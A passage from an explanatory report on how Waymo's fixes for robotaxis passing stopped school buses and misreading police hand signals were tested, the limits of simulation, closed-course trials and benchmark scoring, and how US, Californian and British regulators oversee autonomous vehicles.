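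Simulation removes this limit because it can redraw the scene from the car's new position. Engineers can also generate variants, for example by moving the bus, adding a queue behind the robotaxi or sending a lorry between the car and an officer. They can run thousands of these, but 3/n applies only to the mix of scenes they generated. If the simulated officers stand still while real ones walk about, point and change their minds, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the car will perform on real streets. A simulator in which remote assistance always answers correctly would also have missed the error of 12 January.

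Closed-course tests use real people and vehicles. In December 2025, Austin's school district let Waymo use a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. If each car had approached a bus every five minutes, they would have made 96 approaches. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 3%. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the session was for collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been meant to show that the remedy worked.

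Waymo has also tested its cars with officers on closed courses. *When Stopping Fails* cites a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which assessed Waymo's programme for working with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. According to Waymo, the reviewers found that the programme met an industry guideline for emergency procedures. They also took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active crash scenes.

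That is useful outside evidence about recognition, but Waymo's account doesn't include the number of trials, the gestures or the failures. The car in the crash of 8 May 2026, which led to recall 26E087, had stopped when the officer told it to, so it would have passed a test of recognising the instruction. A test of the failure in that crash has to continue after the car stops, with something blocking its view of the officer for half a minute or more.

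Supervised road tests add real traffic and unplanned behaviour, but rare encounters accumulate slowly. A test car that met 20 stopped school buses a day would need 150 school days to reach 3,000 encounters, though ten cars working near schools would need only 15. Some encounters are also hard to count, because if the supervising driver brakes when the car seems about to pass a bus, nobody knows whether it would have stopped by itself. Engineers can simulate the next few seconds, but the simulation may not match what would have happened on the road.

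Only monitoring after release measures what happens across the whole fleet. Waymo found the 22 September event this way, before any citation. It also sent out the November software in stages, so it could have halted the update if the first cars had done worse. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, in this case in front of children, and only if the software flags them or a person notices them. A car that misclassifies a bus's signals as off may record the pass as normal driving.

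### Scoring rare scenes

Researchers outside Waymo can test their own driving models on *WOD-E2E*, a dataset that the company released in 2025. It contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of everyday driving. The model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a general route instruction, and must output a path for the next few seconds.

Human raters scored several possible paths in each test scene from 0 to 10. If the model's path is close enough to one of these, it receives that path's score, and paths further away score lower. This is fairer than measuring the distance from the original driver's path, because two quite different responses may both be good, such as waiting or going round when a lane is blocked.

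The scoring has two weaknesses for the failures in this report. First, the model doesn't drive the path it plans, so its mistakes have no consequences later in the scene. A model that would hold the car for only ten seconds after a stop order could still get full marks if the scored path is shorter than that. Second, an average over thousands of scenes can hide poor results in one category. If 50 of the scenes involved an officer, failing all of them would barely change the average, and a model that handled all 50 correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 6% in such scenes.

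### Fewer crashes, but still passing buses

Waymo answered the complaints about school buses partly by citing its crash record. In NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

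These figures are compatible with the bus violations. Robotaxis don't get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone, and avoiding the crashes these cause could easily produce a large overall reduction. Passing a stopped bus is illegal because it is dangerous, but most illegal passes injure nobody. If one in 10,000 caused an injury, 100 passes a year would add 0.01 injuries, and even 1,000 would add only 0.1, too few to notice in the fleet's crash rate.

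Serious crashes are also so rare that detecting a change takes years. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, counts 218 injury crashes that all self-driving car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. Only seven involved serious injuries, and there were also two deaths. These numbers are too small to have shown the effect of a few dozen illegal passes in one city.

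A fairer comparison would measure how often human drivers and robotaxis pass a bus when they meet one. Human drivers also pass buses. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Austin's school district recorded a little over 7,000 violations a year, of which Waymo's 24 are a tiny part. But Waymo's cars are also a small part of the city's traffic, so the totals don't show whether humans or robotaxis are worse.

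Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, made a different comparison. About 98% of the people cited in the first term weren't cited again, whereas Waymo kept getting citations. This is the right comparison for judging a remedy, even if Waymo's violations were spread over many cars and few cars were caught twice. The same software drives every car, so a fault that remains in one probably remains in all of them.

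### Who checks from outside?

NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before companies use it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates when something seems wrong. It opened the first school-bus investigation after a media report. A recall obliges the company to provide a remedy, but the usual measure of completion is how many vehicles have received it. By that measure, Waymo had completed its school-bus recall before filing it.

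Federal crash reports can't fill this gap either, because they don't cover a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA had to ask separately for video of incidents that the crash-reporting order didn't cover. Austin's school-bus cameras recorded such violations, but nobody has put similar cameras on police officers directing traffic, so most disobeyed hand signals probably go unrecorded.

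California's rules of April 2026 partly address this. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), which gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, a date before the DMV had adopted the rules. The paper adds that the limit is 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury, and that the DMV can ask for video.

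In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman argued that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that merely keeping a record might be enough to motivate it. The record will still be incomplete, because an officer alone in a junction may be too busy to write a notice about a car that ignored her. Companies must also report their total mileage, but this doesn't show how many officers their cars obeyed.

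Some of the rules on obeying officers' directions are indirect. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its system is designed to follow the state's Vehicle Code when responding to road situations, except where safety requires otherwise. The code requires drivers to obey traffic officers, so the certification should cover hand signals.

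The rules are more explicit about remote staff. Since July 2026, they must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. They must also answer an emergency call within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, at least one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. An official can also electronically order a company's fleet to leave an area, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes.

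An officer therefore has other ways to control a car that ignores her hand signals. In most cases, a company must also complete at least 50,000 test miles before deployment. At the hypothetical rate of one police-directed junction every 20,000 miles, that gives two or three encounters. Even three encounters without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, so the company also needs evidence from closed courses and simulation. The rules require a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which outside experts may help the DMV review.

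The DMV also has more ways to respond when a failure returns. Under its 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit a company's fleet, area, hours, road types or weather, or require a person in the car. The freeway order of November 2026 appears to be one of these restrictions. To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data describing how it has corrected the problem. The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles covered by an open federal recall of their driving system.

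Austin's school district wanted a similar restriction on hours. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo, which made the decision itself, refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent updates were enough. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law.

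Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel acceptably safely and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. These are separate conditions, so a company could not meet the second just by showing that its cars crash less than human drivers. The Act doesn't put a number on "acceptably low". If regulators chose one failure in 1,000 encounters with an officer directing traffic, a company would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars met the standard.
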